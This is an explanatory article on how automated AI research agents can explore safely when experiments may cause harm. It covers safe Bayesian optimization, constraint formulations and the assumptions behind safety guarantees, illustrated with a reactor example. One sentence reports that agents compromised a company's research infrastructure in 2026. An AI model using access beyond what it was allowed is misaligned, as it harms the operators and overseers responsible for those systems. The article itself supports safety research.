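# How automated AI research agents should explore when experiments can cause harm

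## Automated experimenters and the problem of unknown harm

An automated research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little or no human approval of each one. Some of these agents work in laboratories, where they control robots that mix chemicals or grow cells. Others work on machine learning, where an experiment is a program that trains or tests a model. In both settings, some experiments can cause harm, and often nobody knows beforehand which ones. The agent then has to learn which experiments are dangerous by running experiments that may themselves cause harm. Over the past decade or so, researchers in safe Bayesian optimization, constrained bandits and conservative exploration have developed rules for learning under these conditions. Many of these rules come with proofs that depend on assumptions.

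### The experimental loop

The agent proposes an experiment, runs it, measures the outcome, updates its knowledge of the subject, and then proposes the next experiment. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes the laboratory version in more detail. The system stores its current knowledge, usually as a statistical model, and an algorithm uses that model to select an experiment. Software translates the selection into a protocol that machines can execute. Robots carry it out, instruments collect data, and the system updates the model with the analysed result. Adam, the first machine to make new scientific discoveries this way, studied the genes of yeast. It represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, and revised the probability of each. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for early drug discovery, and King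 traces today's "self-driving laboratories" back to Eve.

Things can go wrong at every handover. A sound design can turn into the wrong instructions for an instrument, or a robot can receive the right command and fail physically. Laboratories increasingly use language models to write the commands, and King points out that this demands greater reliability. A false command can wreck equipment or endanger people, which is much more serious than the nuisance of a false sentence in a report.

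Machine learning research follows the same loop without the robot. An agent might propose a new learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts a model), edit the code, launch a training run, read the test scores and decide what to change next. The AI Scientist, a system from 2024, went from an idea to a finished manuscript this way, then simulated a peer review. Running an experiment still affects the world because it uses real computers and networks. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a training service after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

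King also ranks scientific systems from 0 to 5 by how little human intervention they need. At level 3, the system runs the full experimental cycle by itself, but people set the question and the range of possible experiments. At level 4, it formulates its own subsidiary questions. Most of the mathematics of safe exploration fits level 3, because it takes the list of possible experiments as given.

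### How much research agents do now

The best public figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone.

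The volume of agent work matters as much as its success rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Nobody can read and approve each step of that much work. Once people stop approving individual experiments, much of the safety has to come from the rule the agent uses to choose them.

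People are still very much involved in the process, though. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. OpenAI described its system at the time as an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

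### A reactor with a pressure limit

One small example can illustrate most of the theory. An automated reactor makes a chemical in batches. Before each batch, the agent chooses a temperature x between 80 and 140 °C. Afterwards, it measures the yield f(x), which should be high, and the pressure margin g(x), which is the pressure limit minus the highest pressure the batch reached. A margin of 4 bar means the batch stayed 4 bar under the limit, and a negative margin means it went over.

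The margin is the safety function g(x), and a temperature x is safe when g(x) ≥ h, where the threshold h is 0. The agent knows neither curve at the start, and each batch gives it noisy measurements at only one temperature.

Choosing repeatedly among options while seeing only the result of the option chosen is a bandit problem. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine: a gambler facing a row of them learns about a machine only by playing it.) The usual score in such a problem is regret, the total shortfall against always making the best permitted choice. If x⋆ is the best safe temperature, the regret after T batches is

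R(T) = [f(x⋆) − f(x₁)] + [f(x⋆) − f(x₂)] + … + [f(x⋆) − f(x_T)].

If the best safe temperature yields 80% and the first three batches yield 60%, 70% and 78%, the regret is 20 + 10 + 2 = 32 percentage points. Theorists usually ask for sublinear regret, meaning that the average regret per batch, R(T)/T, shrinks towards zero as the number of batches T grows. An agent with that property may waste early batches, but its average yield approaches that of the best safe temperature.

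### Predicting temperatures that nobody has tried

Each batch uses time and material, so the agent should learn as much as it can from every result. Bayesian optimization is a standard method for this. It fits a probabilistic model to all the results so far, uses the model to score every option, runs the option with the highest score, adds the result to the data and repeats. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reviewed 110 papers that used it on physical hardware. They estimate that it needs perhaps tens of experiments, whereas deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, typically needs millions. To use so few experiments, somebody must first reduce the problem to a few adjustable numbers.

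The model is nearly always a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. For each untried temperature x, it gives a mean μ(x), which is the best guess, and a standard deviation σ(x), which is the uncertainty of that guess. A kernel defines how similar two inputs are, which controls how much a result at one temperature affects the prediction at another.

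With a single noise-free result y the arithmetic fits on one line. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation before any data, and let ρ be the correlation between the tried temperature and the untried one. Then

μ(x) = m + ρ(y − m) and σ(x) = s√(1 − ρ²).

Close to the tried temperature ρ is near 1, so the guess follows the result and the uncertainty almost vanishes. Far away ρ is near 0 and the agent knows no more than it did at the start. (More results turn the same calculation into one with matrices.)

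Now some invented numbers. Before any data the model puts the yield at 50%, give or take 20 points, and the margin at 0 bar, give or take 3, at every temperature. The correlation falls with distance d in degrees as exp(−d²/200). The agent runs one batch at 80 °C and gets a yield of 60% and a margin of 4 bar. A confidence bound is an upper or lower limit on the unknown function, here set two standard deviations from the mean:

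| Temperature | Yield, best guess | Yield, upper bound | Margin, best guess | Margin, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 60% | 60% | 4.0 bar | 4.0 bar |
| 85 °C | 59% | 78% | 3.5 bar | 0.7 bar |
| 90 °C | 56% | 88% | 2.4 bar | −2.3 bar |
| 97 °C | 52% | 91% | 0.9 bar | −4.9 bar |
| 110 °C | 50% | 90% | 0.0 bar | −6.0 bar |

Two standard deviations cover about 95% of cases at any one temperature, provided the model is right. But a bound that holds at each temperature separately can easily fail somewhere during a long run, so a safety guarantee needs a stronger one. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) state in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function must lie within β·σ(x) of the mean at every input and at every step of the run. Here δ is the failure probability, and β is the multiplier, which was 2 in the table.

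### Why optimism is dangerous here

A very common way to pick the next trial is to take the option with the highest upper bound, μ(x) + β·σ(x). This is called "optimism under uncertainty" because the agent acts as if the options it is unsure about were good. The approach is hard to fault in ordinary problems, where each mistake does limited harm and gives the agent information. If the option is as good as hoped, the agent has lost nothing, and if it disappoints, its upper bound drops and the agent moves on.

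In the reactor, an agent that is optimistic about yield would choose about 97 °C, because that is far enough from 80 °C for the yield to be very uncertain, and so possibly very high. But under the same model, the pressure has about a 37% chance of exceeding the limit at that temperature.

Subtracting a penalty for overpressure from the yield does little to fix this if the agent is optimistic about the total. The *upper* bound on the margin at 97 °C is a comfortable 6.8 bar, so an optimistic agent assumes that it will incur no penalty. Uncertainty about both the yield and the margin therefore counts in favour of the trial.

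How bad this is depends on whether the agent can make up for the mistake. Suppose 1,000 batches remain. Going from a 60% yield to a perfect one would gain 400 full batches' worth of product. At a 37% risk of rupture, the trial has negative expected value if a rupture does damage worth more than about 670 full batches, lost production included, even if 97 °C gives a perfect yield whenever it is safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an extreme case, in which losses grow without limit as situations become less familiar, and very unfamiliar situations occur so often that their average distance from the familiar is infinite. An agent that always acts in the first round, whatever the situation, can then have infinite expected regret from that round alone. Real losses are finite, but the theorem identifies an assumption that ordinary bandit theory relies on, namely that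 any single action has a bounded expected loss.

Other branches of learning theory also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Some suppose that the environment resets after each episode, others that the agent can always get back from any state to any other. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which neither is true. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes them in advance, so no algorithm, cautious or bold, can guarantee a good result. Caution alone is therefore not enough, and the agent needs some knowledge from outside: a constraint that somebody already understands, a fallback known to be harmless, a person to ask, or a reason to think that similar experiments turn out similarly.

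Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, reach a bleaker conclusion about agents guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent must keep trying everything, because any untested course of action is the best one in some environment. They prove that if the true environment offers no path to near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 every conceivable event either happens or becomes permanently unreachable. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried. The result holds in the limit of infinite time and gives no estimate of how soon either outcome would occur. A reactor controller also does not need to be optimal in every computable environment, so the theorem is better read as a warning against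 asking for that kind of guarantee than as a forecast for laboratory robots.

### Safe and constrained optimization

Stenger and colleagues distinguish constrained optimization, in which only the final answer has to respect a limit, from safe optimization, in which every trial has to respect it. Their example of safe optimization is a chemical process whose reactor temperature must never exceed a critical threshold.

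A common constrained method scores each option by its expected improvement multiplied by the probability that it meets the limit. At 97 °C that probability is about 63%, so the option keeps most of its score and may well be chosen. If the batch goes over the limit, the method treats the result only as information about where the limit is. A safe method first excludes every temperature whose *lower* bound on the margin is negative, which leaves roughly 80 to 86 °C after the one batch at 80 °C. The agent is pessimistic about pressure but can be as optimistic as it likes about yield within this range, so it would pick the top end. The promise of safety on "every trial" still has failure probability δ, because the bounds can be wrong.

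A version between constrained optimization and strict safety gives the agent a failure budget, which lets it break the limit a fixed number of times. Which version fits depends on what happens past the limit. If a relief valve opens and spoils one batch, constrained optimization or a small budget will do, and strict safety would slow the search for little benefit. If the vessel bursts, every trial has to stay within the limit. Machine learning research has both cases. A training run that needs too much memory crashes and wastes an hour, while one that overwrites the only copy of a dataset does damage that no later run can repair.

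## Deciding what counts as harm and how much to allow

In the reactor, one pressure limit separated safe batches from unsafe ones. A real research agent can do several kinds of harm, some much easier to repair than others. *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) lists equipment failures, injuries from laboratory robots, releases of hazardous substances and leaks of sensitive information. It also notes that an agent can make something hazardous while pursuing a harmless goal, and that the effects may take a long time to appear. The agent's developers have to choose what to measure, and then how much of it to allow.

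### The main forms of limit

In the table, x_t is the experiment in trial t of T, f is performance, and x_b is the baseline procedure that people already accept. C_t is the measured harm from trial t, which can be of any kind. p_t is the probability that trial t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The builder sets δ, α, τ, B, ε and κ.

| Limit | Formula | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
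| Every trial safe | P(g(x_t) ≥ h for all t) ≥ 1 − δ | Violations of any size in a fraction δ of runs |
| Share of a baseline's performance | f(x₁) + … + f(x_t) ≥ (1 − α) · t · f(x_b), at every t | Total losses up to a fraction α of the baseline's output |
| Expected cost | E[C_t] ≤ τ | Costs above τ, if lower ones balance them |
| Cost that occurs | P(C_t ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ | Costs above τ in a fraction δ of trials |
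| Cap on violations | number of trials with g(x_t) < h is at most B | B violations of any size |
| Total chance of catastrophe | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T ≥ 1 − ε | A catastrophe with probability ε over the whole run |
| Price on risk | maximize expected value − κ · risk | Any risk, if the expected gain is large enough |

The baseline limit lets good results offset bad ones. Suppose the accepted procedure yields 60% per batch and the agent's total output may fall up to a tenth below that procedure's. Nine ordinary batches and one ruined batch just satisfy the limit, because 9 × 60% equals 10 × 54%. If the agent finds a temperature that yields 80%, it can ruin nearly a third of its batches and still comply. Algorithms for this limit go back to the baseline when the agent's total output nears the minimum allowed. Offsetting is reasonable when the only harm is lost product, since good batches make up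 for bad ones, but it would be absurd for injuries.

### Risk over many trials and many agents

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines catastrophe as any irreparable harm, which includes a serious medical error as well as a larger disaster. The agent's objective is to maximize its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T trials. This is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T, where p_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in trial t. Even a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per trial leaves only about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 1,000 trials without one. To raise that chance to 99%, the agent must keep the risk to about 0.001% per trial.

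It isn't enough for the risk of catastrophe in each trial to shrink as the agent learns. Suppose the risk in trial t is 1/(100 + t), which starts near 1% and falls below 0.1% by the thousandth trial. The average risk per trial goes to zero, yet the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 100/(100 + T) over T trials, which is 9% after 1,000 trials and 1% after 10,000. Sublinear regret has the same weakness, because it limits only the average shortfall. Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for the total chance of catastrophe to go to zero.

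A failure probability can refer to one trial or to a whole run, and people easily confuse the two. If each trial has a 1% chance of a violation, 100 independent trials have a 63% chance of at least one. The guarantee in safe Bayesian optimization is stronger because its δ covers every trial in a run, but it covers only that run. If 200 independent runs each fail at the permitted rate of δ = 0.01, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Keeping that chance to 1% requires a δ of about 0.00005 per run.

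That last figure is simply 0.01 divided by 200. It comes from the union bound, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use to relate different limits:

P(at least one violation) ≤ sum of the separate probabilities = expected number of violations.

The bound holds even when the runs are not independent, which is useful because copies of one agent probably make the same mistakes. If all 200 rely on the same wrong assumption, they may all fail 1% of the time and otherwise not at all. The chance of any failure is then only 1%, but the expected number of failures is still two, because whenever one run fails, all 200 do.

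The sum also grows within a single long project. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone by updating them repeatedly from trial runs. Their guarantee holds through K updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ. With 1,000 updates at δ = 0.001, that lower limit is zero, which provides no assurance. But the number of trial runs needed per update grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.00001 takes little more than twice as many runs per update, and keeps Kδ at 1% for 1,000 updates.

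### Expected cost and actual cost

A limit on expected cost is convenient because averages can be added and are easy to estimate, but it can permit frequent violations. If pressure varies symmetrically between batches at the same temperature, a temperature whose average pressure equals the maximum allowed satisfies the limit on expected cost, even though half of its batches exceed that maximum.

Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the cost that actually occurs. They study choices such as a drug dose, where a larger dose raises both the average side effect and its variability. Their rule, in simplified form, is

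average cost + v√(2 ln(1/δ)) ≤ τ,

where v measures how widely the cost varies at that dose. In their tests, 0.02% of trials exceeded the limit, compared with 13% to 24% under a rule that limited only the expected cost.

The same formula shows how much more margin a smaller δ requires. If v is 1 bar in the reactor, δ = 0.01 requires an average margin of 3.0 bar. The value of 0.00005 from the example with 200 runs, applied here to a single batch, requires 4.5 bar. A 50% larger margin seems a modest increase for a risk 200 times smaller, but the risk falls that much only if very large deviations are as rare as assumed in the formula.

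Safe Bayesian optimization can have this problem too. Fiedler and colleagues require the underlying function to stay above the threshold at every trial, and they treat the remaining variation in the results as measurement noise. That is fine if the variation comes from a noisy pressure gauge, but if the batches themselves vary, a temperature can count as safe while some of its batches exceed the limit.

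### How often and how badly

A limit on the probability of a violation doesn't restrict its size. The formula depends only on whether g(x) is below h, so missing the threshold by 0.1 bar counts the same as missing it by 50 bar.

Suppose two laboratories each run 100 experiments and have five accidents. In the first, every accident costs $1,000. In the second, four cost $1,000 and one costs $100,000. Both laboratories have a 5% accident rate and a 99% value at risk of $1,000. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines value at risk as the smallest cost that a run will not exceed with the stated probability.

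The conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst runs, does distinguish the two laboratories. For the worst 5% of runs, it is $1,000 in the first laboratory and $20,800 in the second. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that chance constraints control the probability of extreme events, while limits on conditional value at risk control their severity.

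Average harm can hide this too. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) evaluates simulated agents trained under four families of constraint and finds substantial violations in the most harmful tenth of episodes. In the navigation tasks, reward collapsed before those episodes came within the limit. In the locomotion tasks, agents could control harm in those episodes and still earn high rewards. So how well a severity limit works seems to depend on the task as well as the algorithm.

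Severity is also hard to estimate, because the worst 5% of 100 runs is only five results. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that methods that learn from such a small fraction of the data are fragile. It also reports that assuming a normal distribution underestimated the risk in its experiments. The estimate also leaves out accidents that have never happened.

### Putting a price on risk

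Another approach is to make risk one of the costs in the objective. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, writes the choice of the next experiment in a self-driving laboratory this way. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

expected usefulness + η · information gained − λ · cost − κ · risk.

This gives the agent a reason to avoid unnecessary risk. Under a fixed limit, a harmless trial and one just inside the limit are equally acceptable, so the agent will take the riskier one for even a tiny improvement in yield.

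With a penalty for harm, a large enough expected gain can justify any risk. Suppose the builder counts an injury as equal to losing 1,000 batches of product. A trial with a 1% chance of injury then carries a penalty of 10 batches, and the agent runs it whenever it expects to gain more than that. After 100 such trials, there is a 63% chance that somebody has been hurt, even though every trial passed the test. Somebody also has to choose κ and estimate the risk, and an estimate that is too low makes the penalty too small. A penalty therefore works best within a hard limit, where it can discourage pointless risks without being the only protection.

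Lagrangian methods penalize the agent for expected cost and adjust the penalty until the agent meets the limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* notes that these methods give no bounds on violations during training. Among the algorithms that learn by acting under a limit on expected total cost, Wachi and colleagues list only one with a safety guarantee during learning. The lack of such a guarantee may not matter for a robot that trains in simulation. But a research agent learns through real experiments, and a guarantee that applies only after learning ends can't prevent the harm those experiments cause.

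### Whether to tolerate some violations

According to *No-Regret Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Noisy and Expensive Hybrid Models* (2023), methods that forbid all violations can get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The reactor might have a second, better range of safe temperatures beyond an unsafe one, and an agent that never crosses the unsafe range will never find it.

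*Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of tuning an industrial drill. A few settings might break the drill bits, but the knowledge gained could make all later drilling faster. The paper's algorithm is allowed a fixed number of failures and adjusts the probability of success it requires for the next trial between 1% and 99%. This threshold rises after a failure, most sharply when few allowed failures remain, and falls gradually while they go unused.

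On a standard test problem with six inputs, 100 trials and 10 permitted failures, the method completed an average of 90 safe trials, compared with 68 and 61 for two methods that ignored the budget. Its final answer was also closer to the optimum, but results varied so much between repetitions that its lead over the better rival is uncertain. A second test used the method to shrink a neural network below 15 kB, with 20 trials and five permitted failures. An oversized network in that test only wastes a trial, which makes it a very strong case for tolerating failures.

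A violation budget can account for severity, which a simple count ignores. *VABO* (2021) deducts an amount for each violation based on its size, using a cost function that the user defines.

Crash-aware methods deal with failures that return no measurement. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020), a four-legged robot learns to jump, and the algorithm receives the jump's height after a success but only a record of the failure otherwise. The simple remedy is to give each failure a fixed bad score, but Stenger and colleagues explain that choosing this score can take considerable expertise, because the model assumes that scores change smoothly at the edge of the crash region. One alternative is to use a pessimistic prediction from the model as the missing score. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) instead adds comparisons in which each crashed setting loses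 to every setting that didn't crash.

Another argument for tolerating some violations is that a guarantee of zero violations may not hold in practice. Proofs of safety usually need strict assumptions about the unknown function. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) drop those assumptions in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, and let the user set the violation rate as low as desired, but not to zero. According to Stenger and colleagues, most applications fix the multiplier β at 2 or 3, which often invalidates the safety guarantee but may still produce usefully "cautious" behaviour.

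Methods designed to explore safely do not always cause fewer violations. *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) compares SafeOpt, a well-known safe method, with ordinary constrained optimization for tuning a motor-driven axis. When SafeOpt adjusted its own model settings, it broke the limits more often than the ordinary method, because it deliberately samples near the edge of the safe region to expand it. Fixing the settings reduced the violations but slowed the search. For the real machine, the researchers chose the constrained method and added separate safety measures.

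One argument against allowing a budget of recoverable failures is that it assumes somebody knows the worst a failure can do before the agent has seen one, when the main difficulty is that the harm is unknown. The total also grows with the number of agents, so allowing 200 agents five failures each allows 1,000 failures. And an agent can learn from a failure only if it notices it. It would easily notice a crashed program, but a script that corrupts a shared dataset without raising an error may look like a success.

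### Matching the limit to the harm

If crashes are recoverable, it is usually enough to cap the number of failures and use a crash-aware model so that the agent doesn't use up the cap in one bad region. The builder should first check that a crash affects only the run that caused it.

A ruined instrument has a replacement cost, so it makes sense to use a penalty for risk or a budget that weights each harm by its severity. If the laboratory can easily afford replacements, limiting the expected cost is enough. If one breakage would end the project, the limit should apply to the worst cases.

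When experiments could injure people, the limit should apply to what actually happens in every trial, because the pressure in a single batch can hurt someone even if the average is safe. A single δ should cover all agents and runs together. An agent should not be allowed to cause more harm because it performed well elsewhere, so neither the baseline limit nor a penalty alone is suitable.

The relevant quantity for an irreversible release is the total chance of catastrophe across every agent and trial for as long as the programme runs. Restarting this total from zero with each project would hide most of the risk.

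None of these limits works well for a finding that is itself dangerous, such as a way to make a pathogen more harmful. The experiment can hurt nobody and release nothing, and still cause harm through what people learn from it. The agent also can't learn a safety function by trial, because measuring the danger means making the discovery. Stenger and colleagues distinguish unknown constraints, which an agent can check only by running the experiment, from known constraints, which it can check beforehand. Dangerous findings need known constraints, so people have to rule out certain questions before the agent starts and restrict who can see the results of closely related questions.

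## Choosing the assumptions that let past experiments vouch for new ones

To keep every trial within a limit, an agent has to judge experiments that nobody has run. Past results help only if someone assumes how they relate to the new experiment, because data alone can't establish that relation. The safety guarantee is therefore only as reliable as that assumption.

### Why guessing can be the best available rule

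No rule beats guessing in the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Suppose that one of two indistinguishable catalysts doubles the yield of every later batch and the other destroys the reactor. A rule that picks catalyst A with probability q, and catalyst B otherwise, fails with probability q if A is the bad one and 1 − q if B is. At least one of these probabilities is ½ or more, so in the worst case the rule does no better than a coin toss. Refusing both catalysts avoids the disaster but permanently gives up the higher yield.

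Some theory avoids this problem by changing what counts as success. Plaut and colleagues point out that one line of work compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. An agent that has destroyed its reactor then counts as successful, because all its remaining actions are equally useless and it can't do worse than the best of them.

### The cost of always acting first

Liaw and Plaut study a more tractable case. In each round, the agent sees a situation x and either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to a procedure it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the agent learns the reward only by committing. A familiar situation is placed at the origin, so the distance ‖x‖ measures how unfamiliar x is. The procedure works well at the origin, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance.

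Their theorem about agents that always commit in the first round takes three steps to prove:

1. Let the reward for committing be 1 − L‖x‖, which is 1 at the origin and falls steadily with distance. This satisfies every condition of the model.
2. Abstaining earns 0, so committing to the first situation x₁ causes a regret of at least 0 − (1 − L‖x₁‖) = L‖x₁‖ − 1.
3. The expected regret of that round is therefore at least L times the average distance, minus 1. If the average distance is infinite, so is the expected regret, and later rounds can't reduce it because regret is never negative.

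Most situations can look ordinary even when the average distance is infinite. If the chance of a distance of R or more is 1/R for every R above 1, half of all situations lie within a distance of 2, but the average is still infinite. The same proof works for an agent that commits with some fixed probability, or one that abstains for a fixed number of rounds before committing.

When the average distance is finite, the formula in step 3 gives a finite number. Even then, with L = 0.1 and an average distance of 50, expected regret in the first round alone can reach 4 units, four times the maximum reward for any round. An agent can avoid this by checking how unfamiliar the situation is before it acts.

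### When everything is unfamiliar

Caution has a limit too. Liaw and Plaut's other theorem concerns a run of T rounds in which every situation lies at distance T from the origin. Imagine two possible worlds:

- In the harmful world, committing earns 1 − L‖x‖, which is 1 − LT at that distance.
- In the harmless world, committing always earns 1.

Both rewards equal 1 at the origin and satisfy the limit L. Until the agent first commits, it sees the same things in both worlds, so its decision to commit can't depend on which one it is in. Suppose a fair coin determines the world. If the agent ever commits, it has an even chance of losing LT − 1 on that round, so its expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2. If it never commits, there is an even chance that it passed up a reward of 1 in each of T rounds, so its expected regret is T/2. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, these figures are 499.5 and 500.

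Both grow in proportion to T, so no rule achieves sublinear regret here, even though the agent has a harmless default, a procedure that works somewhere and a limit on how fast rewards change. That limit is useful only close to something the agent already knows.

(The situations have to move further away as the run gets longer for this proof to work. If they always come from one fixed distribution, ever fewer of them lie beyond a growing radius, and Liaw and Plaut give a cautious algorithm that does achieve sublinear regret.)

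### A safe seed

Safe Bayesian optimization starts from a safe seed, a non-empty set S₀ of experiments with

g(x) ≥ h for every x in S₀.

One safe experiment is enough to start exploring. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) states that without a control that is safe from the outset, "safe learning cannot be initiated". The paper's own assumption is slightly weaker, requiring only that each starting control be safe with probability at least 1 − ε. Starting with more safe experiments speeds up exploration but isn't necessary for safety.

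For the reactor, the seed might be 80 °C, because operators have run hundreds of batches there. Those records are good evidence about the old reactor with the old feedstock, but much weaker evidence if the agent has changed the solvent. The seed alone permits only the experiments in it, so the agent needs a further assumption before it can try 81 °C.

### A limit on how fast safety can change

The simplest such assumption is a known Lipschitz constant L:

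|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all x and x′,

where d is the distance between two experiments. If the agent has a lower confidence bound ℓ(x) on the safety of a tested experiment, then g(x′) is at least ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′). The agent may run x′ if this is at least h.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) extends this step to a whole run by induction. The seed is safe. If everything certified so far is safe, the inequality guarantees that the next addition is safe as well. So the agent stays safe for as long as its confidence bounds hold, which they do throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. Fiedler and colleagues remove even that δ by assuming that measurement errors never exceed a known size E. The rule is then

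y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where y is the measured value, and the guarantee holds with certainty if L and E are right.

In the reactor, suppose the margin at 80 °C measures 4 bar, the gauge is never off by more than 0.5 bar, and the agent assumes the margin changes by at most 0.25 bar per degree. The agent can then certify temperatures up to (4 − 0.5)/0.25 = 14 degrees higher, or 94 °C. If the margin can actually change by 0.5 bar per degree, it could be as low as 3.5 − 7 = −3.5 bar at 94 °C, so the agent could run a batch certified as safe that is as much as 3.5 bar over the pressure limit.

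Fiedler and colleagues prefer to base safety on a number like 0.25 bar per degree because engineers can at least discuss it. Data can show that this number, L, is too low, but not that it is high enough. If a batch at 85 °C measures 1.5 bar, the true margin has fallen by at least 1.5 bar in five degrees, even after allowing for the gauge, so L must be at least 0.3. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, explains that unless every input has been sampled, data can provide a lower confidence bound on the constant but not an upper one, because a steeper stretch might lie between the samples. Sampling more densely to look for one doesn't solve the problem, because those samples must already be safe.

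The assumption also becomes less useful when an experiment has many adjustable inputs. If each result certifies a tenth of the range on either side, in every input, five experiments cover one input, but covering six inputs takes 5⁶ = 15,625. Liaw and Plaut's regret bound also grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### A limit on roughness

Gaussian-process methods usually assume a limit on the RKHS norm instead. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is the set of functions that one can build by adding weighted copies of a kernel k, together with the limits of such sums. For a function g(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + α_N k(x, x_N), the norm is

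‖g‖ = √(sum over all i and j of αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)),

and the assumption is that ‖g‖ ≤ B for a known number B.

The norm measures roughness relative to the kernel. With the kernel exp(−d²/200), where d is the temperature difference in °C, a margin curve that passes through 4 bar at both 80 and 85 °C has a norm of at least 4.1. A curve that falls from 4 bar to −4 bar between those temperatures has a norm of at least 16.5. An agent that assumes the norm is at most B = 5 can therefore rule out such a fall without testing it.

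Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, turn B directly into a certificate. They replace L · d(x, x′) with B · d_k(x, x′), where

d_k(x, x′)² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′).

With a lower bound of 3.5 bar at 80 °C and B = 5, the agent can certify temperatures up to about 87 °C. Doubling B as a precaution lowers the limit to about 83 °C, and a large enough overestimate stops exploration altogether. The norm is useful mainly because it also determines how wide the model's confidence bounds must be, so the agent can combine all its results instead of relying on the nearest one.

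Nobody knows what B should be. Engineers may have an intuition for a rate in bar per degree, but hardly any have one for an RKHS norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that there is at present no way to derive an upper bound on the norm from the usual engineering knowledge. When Fiedler and colleagues ran a safe algorithm 10,000 times with the correct norm, it never broke the safety limit. With a norm that was too low, 1,338 runs broke it, whereas δ = 0.01 permits only about 100.

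As with L, a finite set of results generally gives only an underestimate of the norm. Methods that claim more need a further assumption. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) extrapolates from how the estimate grows as samples become denser, which requires extra smoothness and the ability to sample the function safely and without noise. Tokmak and colleagues compare the unknown function with randomly generated ones. Their guarantee assumes that the unknown function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions, which seems hard to check when the function is unknown.

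### Harm that is linear in known features

A stronger assumption gives much longer reach. Suppose people know which features φ(x) of an experiment contribute to harm, and that the contributions simply add up:

harm(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_dφ_d(x) ≤ c.

The agent knows the features and the limit c but not the weights θ. (In terms of the safety function, g(x) = c − harm(x) and h = 0.)

Suppose the reactor's pressure can safely rise by at most 4 bar. The feature u is the number of ten-degree steps the agent heats the reactor above 80 °C, and v is the number of extra doses of catalyst. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) shows how to get a starting safe set from a limit S on the overall size of the weights, √(θ₁² + θ₂²). If S = 2, the agent knows before running anything that every experiment with √(u² + v²) ≤ 4/2 = 2 is safe.

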